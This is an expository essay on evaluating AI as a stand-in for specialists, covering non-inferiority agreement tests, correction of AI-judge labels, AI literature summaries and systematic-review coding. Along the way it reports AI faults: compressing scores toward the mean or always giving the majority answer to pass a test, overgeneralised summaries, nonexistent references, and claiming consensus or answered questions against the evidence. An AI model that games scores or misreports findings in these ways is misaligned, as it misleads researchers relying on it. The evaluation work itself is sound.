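An AI can also reduce its error by keeping its scores close to the mean. For a given correlation r with the reference scores, the squared error is smallest when the standard deviation of the AI's scores is r × s_H, where s_H is the standard deviation of the reference scores. An AI that correlates with referees at 0.5 therefore gets closest to their scores by spreading its own half as widely, so it would rarely rate a paper as outstanding or hopeless. Researchers can guard against this by reporting a rank correlation, the spread of the AI's scores and the error of an assessor that always gives the mean.

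### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has a natural threshold above which an AI is good enough to replace a specialist. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing instead whether the AI represents a group of people at least as well as a member of that group does.

At least three people, preferably experts, label the same sample of items as the AI. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough. The researcher then sets one person aside and measures how closely that person and the AI each match the remaining people. For categories, the match on an item is the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer. For scores, it is the root-mean-square distance from the remaining people's scores, where a smaller distance means a closer match.

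The AI gets a point for an item if it matches the others at least as well as specialist j does, and specialist j gets a point for matching at least as well as the AI. When they tie, both get a point. Dividing the points by the number of items gives two "advantage probabilities", ρ_AI and ρ_j. A one-sided t-test then tries to reject the hypothesis that the AI is worse by at least a margin ε:

ρ_AI ≤ ρ_j − ε

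t = (ρ_j − ρ_AI − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference in points per item and n is the number of items. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the AI has beaten specialist j. The researcher repeats the procedure with each person set aside in turn and corrects for having run several tests. If the AI beats at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose that on 100 items the AI matches the other specialists better on 16, specialist j matches them better on 22, and the two tie on 62. Then ρ_AI is 0.78, ρ_j is 0.84 and s is about 0.62. With ε at 0.2, t is about −2.3 and the p-value is about 0.013, so the AI counts as beating specialist j, even though j did slightly better. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.26, so the AI does not count as beating j.

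The margin is meant to reflect how much cheaper the AI is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, partly because experts cost more and partly because they are more reliable and harder to beat. The test is therefore most lenient when an AI would replace a specialist. That may be sensible for labelling thousands of items, but when an AI referees a proof, the time saved hardly makes up for publishing a false theorem. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that a researcher can justify, and list the consequences of mistakes among the possible grounds.

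The experiments covered ten datasets and six models of the GPT-4o generation. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

One model in these experiments behaved much like the always-average assessor. In a dataset of summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5, 89% of the consistency ratings were 5. Mistral-7B, a small model, also gave mostly 5s. It had the best average advantage probability on the whole dataset, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass on consistency, because it would tie on at least 89% of the items. They correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority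 answer is, so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

They also offer a version for when only one expert is available, which tests whether the AI comes closer to the expert's labels than non-experts do. In scientific work, this could show that an AI is a better stand-in for a specialist than a scientist from another field, but not that it is as good as a second specialist.

### When every paper has different referees

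The original test needs the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*, which would make the method usable on ordinary referee scores as long as each paper has at least three. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then swaps one of the three for the AI's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of the draws,

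alpha_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − alpha_human) > alpha_human

The second term is the margin, which is a tenth of the disagreement among the humans. If human alpha is 0.34, the margin is 0.066, and alpha for the mixed panels has to stay above about 0.27.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. On four datasets, no model passed with the default prompt. So it means little to say that AI can or can't replace human raters without naming the task.

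One of the image datasets also had known right answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A margin that grows with human disagreement becomes too wide when the humans hardly agree. In simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Agreement among journal referees is not far above 0.2, and among reviewers of funded NIH proposals it was close to zero. On such material, an AI's pass would reflect the referees' disagreement as much as the AI's ability.

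An AI can also pass by agreeing with the majority. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views, an AI that agreed with the larger group usually passed, and one that agreed with a much smaller group rarely did. They suggest testing the AI against each group separately when a panel's members were chosen for their different perspectives. Alternatively, a researcher can fail an AI that raises or lowers agreement by more than the margin.

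### Margins and costly errors

Both tests are non-inferiority tests, in which the AI counts as worse by more than the margin until the data show otherwise. In an ordinary comparison, failing to find a significant difference is often taken as a success, even though a study of very few papers can easily miss a real difference.

Two results from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* show how much the choice of margin matters. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were both statistically indistinguishable from each paper's best human referee on the share of review items that specialists rated as good in every respect. But the 95% confidence intervals leave room for Claude to be up to 3.2 percentage points worse than that referee, and Gemini up to 6.7. If the margin allowed an AI to be up to five points worse, only Claude would pass. The study set no margin, and anyone choosing one now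 could already know which models would pass, so it has to be fixed before the data come in.

Average agreement can also be high when an AI misses the most serious errors. Suppose 10 of 200 papers have a fatal flaw. An AI that approves all 200 agrees with a perfect panel on 95% of them but misses all 10 flawed papers. Two measures distinguish missed flaws from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of flawed papers that the AI flags, here zero, and specificity is the share of sound papers that it leaves alone, here 100%. A journal mainly concerned with avoiding false results could set a strict margin for sensitivity and a looser one for specificity, since a human can check a false alarm.

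Measuring how often an AI misses rare errors takes more flawed papers than a random sample is likely to contain. If a sample had ten flawed papers and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level would take at least 59 flawed papers, even if the AI caught every one. Researchers therefore have to collect papers with known errors or plant errors in sound papers, though planted errors may be easier to find.

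### Correcting AI labels with a small expert sample

An AI that fails these tests may still be useful for estimating a rate over a large body of work, such as the share of papers with a certain fault, if specialists check a sample of its labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used an AI judge (a language model that grades or compares assessments) to label whether criticisms from different reviewers made the same point, because the 65,704 pairs were too many for people to read. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, the judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%.

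*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction from the two ways in which an AI judge can say yes. Let θ be the true rate and p the rate that the judge reports. The judge says yes to a share of the true cases equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly says yes to a share of the others equal to 1 − specificity:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

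Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge calls 6% of the pairs similar, the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 3.3%. Among 1,000 pairs, about 33 would really be similar, and the judge would find 29 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 31 of the other 967. The judge would therefore be wrong about more than half of the pairs it called similar, even though it classified 92.7% of the labelled pairs correctly.

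The correction is only as good as the sample behind it. The published percentages imply that people had judged 94 of the 164 pairs not similar and that the AI judge got three of those wrong. With one more error, the corrected rate would be 2.1%; with one fewer, 4.6%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

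Here q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and n is the number of items that only the judge has labelled. The numbers of true cases and other cases that people have labelled are m₁ and m₀. For the 3.3% estimate, the formula gives a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, almost all of it from uncertainty in the specificity, so labelling more pairs with the AI judge would hardly reduce it. Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing up the human labelling. In this case, people would label about eight dissimilar pairs for every similar one.

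Lee and colleagues show that when specialists have to label a sample anyway, it is often better to estimate the rate from their labels alone. If the AI's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected AI estimate can have a lower variance than the estimate from the specialists' labels, even with unlimited AI labels. The requirement is stricter when the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven AI judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

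Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the specialists' labels both as evidence in their own right and to correct the AI's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, with confidence intervals that hold whatever the quality of the AI. In its simplest form,

estimate = average AI label on the unchecked items + average of (specialist's label − AI label) on the checked items

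Suppose an AI finds a certain flaw in 60% of 1,900 papers. Specialists and the AI both check another 100 papers, drawn at random from the same collection. The specialists find the flaw in 50 of them and the AI finds it in 58. The AI's rate is 8 points too high on these papers, so subtracting 8 from 60 gives a corrected estimate of 52%. If the AI and the specialists disagree on 12 of the 100 papers, the standard error of this estimate is about 3.6 points, compared with 5 points using the specialists' 100 labels alone. Specialists would have to label about 200 papers to reach the same precision without the AI.

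*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula that multiplies every AI label by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI, and setting it to 1 gives the version above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the AI is, and with a well-chosen λ it is never less precise than an estimate from the specialists' labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference needs a checked sample that resembles the rest of the material. The sample of 164 pairs didn't, because about 43% of them were similar, far more than in the rest. The AI judge called slightly too few of the sampled pairs similar, so the simple formula would have raised the 6% to 9.7%, when the true figure was probably nearer 3%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator works despite such a difference, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets. These rates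 may differ if the labelled pairs were unusually hard or easy.

That condition often fails when a study uses one AI judge to compare two sources, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the calibration. Fiedler had an AI judge mark two models' answers to biology questions from a standard benchmark. J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying one model's calibration to both wrongly indicated, with high confidence, that the better model was worse.

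The same could happen in a study that uses an AI judge to grade human and AI reviews of the same papers. The judge may recognise mistakes more easily in one kind of prose than in the other, and a correction based only on human reviews would then distort the comparison. Fiedler recommends checking a sample from each source and reporting J for each, with confidence intervals. When J is low, he advises treating the estimates with more caution instead of looking for a more sophisticated formula.

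Even a good correction only brings the AI's labels into line with those of whoever labelled the sample. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as correct and leave disagreement among the labellers for later work. When specialists disagree as much as they did about whether a criticism was incorrect, using a different specialist's labels could change the measured sensitivity, and therefore the corrected rate. The correction also applies only to the collection as a whole, so a funder can use it to estimate that about 52% of papers have a flaw, but an editor can't use it to determine whether a particular paper has one.

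## Can an AI summary stand in for a specialist's reading of the literature?

A funder who wanted to know where research on high-temperature superconductors stood would once have asked a physicist in the field. A good answer involves summarizing individual papers without changing their claims, knowing which papers matter, and saying what researchers in the field believe and where they disagree. The funder can now ask a language model for all of this in one request.

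### Condensing one paper

A summary can get every number right and still claim more than the study did. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries for this fault. Ten models had written the summaries from 200 abstracts and 100 full articles in leading journals. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it extended a result about the people studied to a whole category of people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

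For example, one abstract reported on a procedure that reroutes blood through the veins of patients at risk of losing a leg. It concluded that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, wrote in its summary that the procedure "is a safe and effective treatment option", which turned a cautious report on one group of patients into a general endorsement.

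Medical experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that an AI summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio between the percentages of summaries with this fault is smaller. If 20% of the experts' summaries had it, for example, the AI figure would be about 55%.

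The individual models' odds ratios against the experts also varied widely around the average, from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Anthropic's Claude models, whose summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals. The test is also strict. It counts a claim as broader even when the change is from saying that coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats to saying that it "does not significantly increase" them, which many doctors would let pass. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

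Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The share of DeepSeek's medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46% to 87%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. One possible cause of the whole pattern is that models rate sweeping statements as more credible than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated such conclusions higher than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred them for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked them.

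Studies of 2026 models have tested related faults with other methods, so they don't show a simple trend. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five mostly small models paraphrase single sentences stating scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded. In rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. An AI judge scored these changes. It agreed with the human raters' consensus more than the average rater did, but the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

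The newest GPT models can make the opposite error and understate claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs to hold up under peer review. GPT-6-Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, compared with 15% and 0.2% for GPT-4o. Two PhD students checked Astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. The models added no such qualifications when asked only to polish the text. The study tested revisions rather than summaries, but its results suggest that the user's request can determine whether a claim comes out too strong or too weak.

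*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on five collections of texts, only some of them scientific. Crowd workers rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for faithfulness and informativeness, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. Readers who choose a summary by how well it reads would therefore tend to pick the less faithful one.

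In medicine, AI summaries come closer to matching human ones. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* found that ChatGPT captured papers' main points as well as people did, though its errors tended to be worse. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared AI and expert summaries of an international consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries, so experts had already decided what the evidence meant.

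### Finding the papers that matter

A faithful summary of the wrong papers is of little use. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, compared literature searches for eight new research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic chose up to 50 of the most important papers. Students from outside the project gave three AI systems from mid-2025 the same background and goal, with the same limit of 50 papers. Less than 6% of the papers appeared on both lists, by this measure:

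overlap = papers on both lists / papers on either list

Readers can also use the published counts to calculate two more informative figures: how many of the specialists' papers each AI found, and how many of each AI's papers the specialists considered relevant.

| System | Papers listed | Also on specialists' lists | Overlap | Share of specialists' 194 papers found | Share of AI's papers judged relevant |
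|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 4.3% | 9% | 62% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 5.4% | 9% | 87% |
| Gemini | 325 | 11 | 2.2% | 6% | 52% |

Low overlap does not by itself mean the AI chose badly. Suppose a topic has 200 relevant papers and two specialists each pick 25 of them at random. On average they would share about three, an overlap of about 7%, even though every choice is relevant. Real specialists would presumably share more, because some papers are central to a topic. But Hell and colleagues had only one specialist per project, so nobody knows how much a second specialist would have agreed with the first.

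The study counted a paper as shared only if both lists put it in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". This rule had little effect on the count. Ignoring the categories would add at most 14 matches across all three systems, judging by the number of distinct papers on the AI lists that were missing from the specialists' lists.

The last two columns of the table point in different directions. Deep Research offered 119 relevant papers that the specialists had left out, so it could clearly add to a search. But it missed about nine in ten of the papers that they considered most important, which makes it a poor replacement for one. Hell and colleagues observed that the AI systems followed the keywords of the project, while the specialists also chose foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields. (Specialists may also have unwritten reasons for ignoring a paper that looks relevant.)

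The references themselves have become more reliable. Of the mid-2025 references that were not on the specialists' lists, 3% were to papers that did not exist and 64% had at least one wrong detail, such as the first author or the title. When the researchers repeated one project, on a theory of the early universe, with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in July 2026, they found no such errors. But the newer model still listed only four of the specialist's 14 papers, the same number as ChatGPT-4o. This was only one project, so neither result establishes a trend.

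In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had five AI tools repeat a search done for a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The original search had found 102 articles containing the phrase. In the summer of 2026, the best AI tool found 42 of them. The main obstacle was access. After the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code went from 15 to 79.

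Finding a phrase is easier than judging a paper's importance. Only 18 of the 102 articles discussed the Spanish plume in any depth. Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM each recognised those 18 when given all 102, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Someone relying on these tools would think the phenomenon had received far more study than it has.

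### Saying what a field believes

High-temperature superconductivity is a hard test of the third job. Since 1986, physicists have studied cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and they still disagree about what causes this. In *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, PNAS, 2026), twelve specialists tested whether AI could answer questions about this literature as an expert would.

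The panel recommended 15 review articles. The researchers collected the papers cited in them, added 28 recent ones, and used a language model to pick out the 1,726 that reported experiments. The specialists then wrote 67 questions with answers. Some were factual, such as at what level of chemical doping a particular electronic change occurs, and others concerned unresolved disputes. The rubric covered balance between competing views, comprehensiveness, succinctness, supporting evidence and the relevance of any images.

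ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro searched the web. Two other systems worked from the 1,726 papers: NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, and a custom system that could also retrieve figures. Nine specialists graded the text of the answers as good (2), acceptable (1) or bad (0), without knowing which system had written them. Two graded the images.

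NotebookLM scored highest on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence, and its lead over every other system was statistically significant. The significance tests published by Guo and colleagues also imply a ranking of the other systems, although many of the differences between them were not significant.

| System | Source of papers | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | Selected collection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
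| Custom system | Selected collection | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini | Web | 3 | 2 | 3= |
| ChatGPT-4o | Web | 4 | 5 | 3= |
| Perplexity | Web | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 | Web | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The published accounts conflict on succinctness. The paper gives NotebookLM a slight advantage, but Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, call it the least succinct of the six systems. The custom system beat Perplexity on images, and no other system regularly supplied them.

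Guo and colleagues conclude that AI systems give better answers when they work from a selected set of papers. But the custom system, which had those papers, ranked fifth on evidence, which suggests that good sources are not enough. The researchers blame its simple method of retrieving text. The two systems with the selected papers also had instructions to present different points of view, which the rubric rewarded. The paper describes no such instruction for the web-based systems, so the prompt may explain some of the two systems' higher scores for balance.

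The specialists were surprised by how competent many of the answers were, and all six systems answered the factual question about doping well. The systems did much worse when a question required connecting different experiments. One question asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of phase at absolute zero that might explain their odd behaviour. The panel expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers gave only a few of them. The systems missed papers in the collection that never used the phrase "quantum critical point", although a specialist would have known that the experiments in them were relevant.

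Other answers gave outdated claims as if they were current. NotebookLM cited early evidence about how electrons pair in one group of cuprates without saying that later work had overturned it, although the later papers were in its collection. The web-based systems mixed speculation with accepted results. None of the systems could reason from the data in a figure. A specialist can work out the size of a magnetic vortex from the scale bar on a published image, but the systems had to rely on the paper's text.

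These answers date from December 2024, and several of the specialists have since noticed that newer models handle text better. The study also didn't include specialists' own answers in the blind grading, so it shows how far the systems fell short of the panel's expectations but not how they compare with a typical physicist.

In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) had language models score how strongly each of about 18,000 highly cited papers supported nine explanations of superconductivity. The scores produced a plausible history of the field. For instance, support for magnetic explanations rose quickly after the discovery of cuprates. In tests on 50 papers, the overall pattern changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt, and somewhat more when they changed the model. But a stable pattern could still differ from a specialist's reading of the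 same papers. A tally also gives more weight to the explanations physicists publish most about, and Cheng and colleagues warn that an explanation with few papers behind it isn't necessarily wrong.

Describing a field's beliefs includes saying which questions are still open. Current models can often recognise open questions but fail to say clearly that they are open, according to *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026). The study took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models and kept those papers out of the search results. When asked for a yes-or-no judgement, GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said this plainly for only 8% of them and usually described related work as having mostly answered the question. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger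 gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

A recent result from Al Kalbani and colleagues is much more favourable to AI synthesis. They gave three AI tools all 102 Spanish plume articles and asked for a critical synthesis on ten themes. Two specialists graded the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A was the lead author of the human review, and reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on it.

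| Synthesis | A: accuracy | A: insight | A: average of five criteria | B: accuracy | B: insight | B: average of five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

An average of 4.32 from someone who had reviewed the same literature is high praise. But reviewer B gave the same synthesis 2.82 and found all three syntheses uninsightful, so the case for AI here depends heavily on which specialist is asked. The tools also benefited from the human review, which had identified the problems behind four of the ten themes. When asked where the literature agreed, all three tools overstated the agreement. NotebookLM's synthesis described "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it.

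### Which omissions a non-specialist could notice

A careful reader from another field can catch a missing qualification by comparing the summary with the abstract. For example, a reader needs no medical training to notice that the abstract describes one group of patients while the summary describes patients in general. Quotations are just as easy to check. NotebookLM attributed a sentence to an article on the Spanish plume, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. A search of the article would have shown that it wasn't there.

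A reader who asks for a full list of papers, and of the sites that blocked the tool, can also detect some gaps in a search, such as thin coverage of older work or of a particular journal. The five tools in Al Kalbani and colleagues' test together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, and only 13 of the 35 in the journal *Weather*.

A non-specialist can also have the AI check its own account of the cited papers, one at a time. On the questions from newly accepted papers, three of the models Zyskind tested produced 43 claims that a cited paper had answered all or nearly all of a question, and 34 were wrong. When the same models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. But this check only works for papers the summary mentions.

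Only a reader who knows the subject would notice some other faults. One of the Spanish plume syntheses said that a warm conveyor belt, a stream of rising warm air, brings cooler air. Another described the plume as warm and moist, although the original definition is of warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a reader who checked the sources could have found support for the error. Reviewer A also noticed that none of the three syntheses mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa, which is central to the dispute over where the plume originates. Checking every sentence against its source would not have revealed that omission.

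## Can AI do the expert coding in a systematic review?

In a systematic review, reviewers try to find every study that answers a narrow question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, using criteria they fix in advance. They screen thousands of titles and abstracts, read the articles that might qualify, and extract each study's design and results into a table. They may also check whether the authors reported everything a standard checklist asks for. They then rate each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its conduct distorted the result. Two people usually do each step independently and then resolve any disagreements. If the studies are similar enough, a meta-analysis combines their results into a pooled estimate.

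Reviewers record each decision separately, so researchers can compare AI and human coding item by item. AI does best on items a paper states outright, such as the number of participants, and worst on items a reader has to infer from an incomplete account.

### Screening and data extraction

Christian Cao and colleagues at the University of Toronto report the strongest results for AI in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025). They compared their system, otto-SR, with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews and 4,495 data points from seven reviews.

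| Measure | otto-SR | Graduate-level researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies found (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies excluded (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search returns 10,000 citations, of which 50 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would find 48 of the 50 and let through about 209 ineligible ones. The humans would find 41 and let through about 189.

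The reference standard for screening was the original reviewers' own decisions. The comparison shows that otto-SR reproduced those decisions better than other researchers with graduate training did, but it can't show that otto-SR screens better than the original reviewers, who would score 100% by definition. If they had overlooked an eligible study, otto-SR would have been marked wrong for including it. For extraction, the reference standard was the original entries after blinded adjudicators had checked them.

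The system ran on GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, according to the UBC Wiki, and its makers had not released it as of 2026. Its extraction error rate of 6.9% is low for an AI tool. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, cite a review of earlier studies in which AI tools had extraction error rates of 4% to 31%, with a median of 14%. They also cite research in which people made errors in up to half of the data elements they extracted.

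### What an error does to the pooled estimate

An error rate doesn't reveal how much damage the errors do. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each study counts in proportion to its precision. If study i has the result yᵢ and the standard error sᵢ, then

wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ²

pooled estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with standard error 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

Let p be one study's share of the total weight. Leaving that study out moves the pooled estimate by

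p / (1 − p) × (pooled estimate − result of the missing study)

When screening misses one trial in ten, the harm to the review depends on what that trial found. Suppose ten equally precise trials of a blood pressure drug, each with a standard error of 6 points, give a pooled reduction of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7, so the effect is statistically significant. If screening misses a trial that found a reduction of exactly 4, the estimate stays the same and the interval barely widens. If it misses one that found a reduction of 13, the estimate falls to 3, with an interval from −0.9 to 6.9, and the effect is no longer significant.

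Missed studies make the pooled estimate less precise, but they don't bias it if the misses are unrelated to the results. Compared with finding every study, finding 81.7% of equally weighted studies gives a confidence interval about 11% wider, and finding 96.7% gives one about 2% wider. Misses that depend on the results are worse because they bias the estimate. If authors leave disappointing outcomes out of their abstracts, a screener who relies on abstracts will tend to miss the trials in which the drug failed, and the pooled estimate will be too favourable.

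A wrong extraction moves the estimate by p times the size of the error. Dropping a minus sign, so that a reduction of 4 becomes a rise of 4, would lower the pooled reduction in the example from 4 points to 3.2, which is again not significant. Errors in a study's precision can do more harm. Papers often report a standard error where the reviewer needs a standard deviation, and with 100 participants in each group the first is a tenth of the second. Someone who confuses them gives the trial 100 times its proper weight. One trial in ten would then make up 92% of the pooled estimate. (Meta-analyses that allow for real differences between studies spread the weight more evenly, which limits the damage.)

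Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analysis of 12 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for its reviews of health evidence. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have come out after the original searches. In the new analyses, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Presenting the work at a conference in May 2026, Cao called the performance "superhuman" and said it took two days. But two people had checked otto-SR's screening and extraction before these analyses, so the changed conclusions came from an AI and human reviewers together.

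### Reporting checklists

Answering a checklist item can require judgement even when it looks like extraction. STROBE is a 22-item checklist of what a report of an observational study should contain. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compares STROBE assessments of 17 rheumatology articles. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and five human reviewers, three of them junior and one senior, applied the checklist to the articles, whose authors had already filled in their own. They could answer yes, no or not applicable.

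Overall agreement was 85.0%, with an AC1 (the chance-corrected measure that stays high when one answer dominates) of 0.826. Both models always agreed with every human on whether an article had an informative abstract, stated its objectives and discussed its limitations. The articles came from leading journals and nearly always had these sections, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the models can code well.

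Agreement was poor on item 12d, which covers how a study that followed people over time dealt with participants who dropped out. AC1 between Gemini and the senior reviewer was −0.252, which, with 17 articles and three possible answers, corresponds to giving the same answer on only two articles.

For example, a paper's flowchart might show 500 patients at the start and 430 after two years. The results table covers 430, but the text never mentions the other 70. An experienced reader can see that the authors analysed only the patients who stayed, and may answer yes, while an AI that requires an explicit statement will answer no. Bilgin and colleagues think this is the likely explanation, and conclude that the models rely on surface wording.

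But the models' instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. The prompt required them to answer no whenever information was implicit or incomplete, and not to infer anything. It also ruled out explanations, so nobody can check the reasons for the answers. A model that could have worked out what happened to the 70 patients would still have had to answer no. Repeating the test with inference allowed would show whether the models lacked the ability.

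The senior reviewer was also only one person. Both models had fair agreement with the authors and the junior reviewers on the same item. The models agreed more with the senior reviewer than with the authors on whether the paper described its sensitivity analyses (checks of whether a result holds under different assumptions). The authors rated their own papers more generously.

AI can also err in the other direction. An AI-supported review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, describes a study in which models checked 52 life science papers for practices such as randomisation and blinding. The best model was about 90% accurate and a single human about 86%, but the models tended to report that a practice had been followed when the paper didn't mention it. A team that uses AI for such checks therefore needs to know in which direction its model and prompt err.

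### Does a virus cause breast cancer?

Some reviews ask how far each paper supports a causal claim, which requires knowledge of the subject. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study led from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, tested AI on this task with 24 papers about a virus resembling mouse mammary tumour virus. Researchers disagree about whether the virus causes breast cancer in people.

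Seven experts from fields such as oncology and virology assessed the papers, with three experts assigned to each. They filled in a 77-item template, with items ranging from the type of study to ten criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer. A trainee clinician-scientist answered the items that needed no specialist knowledge. Each paper typically took more than two hours. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed the same template.

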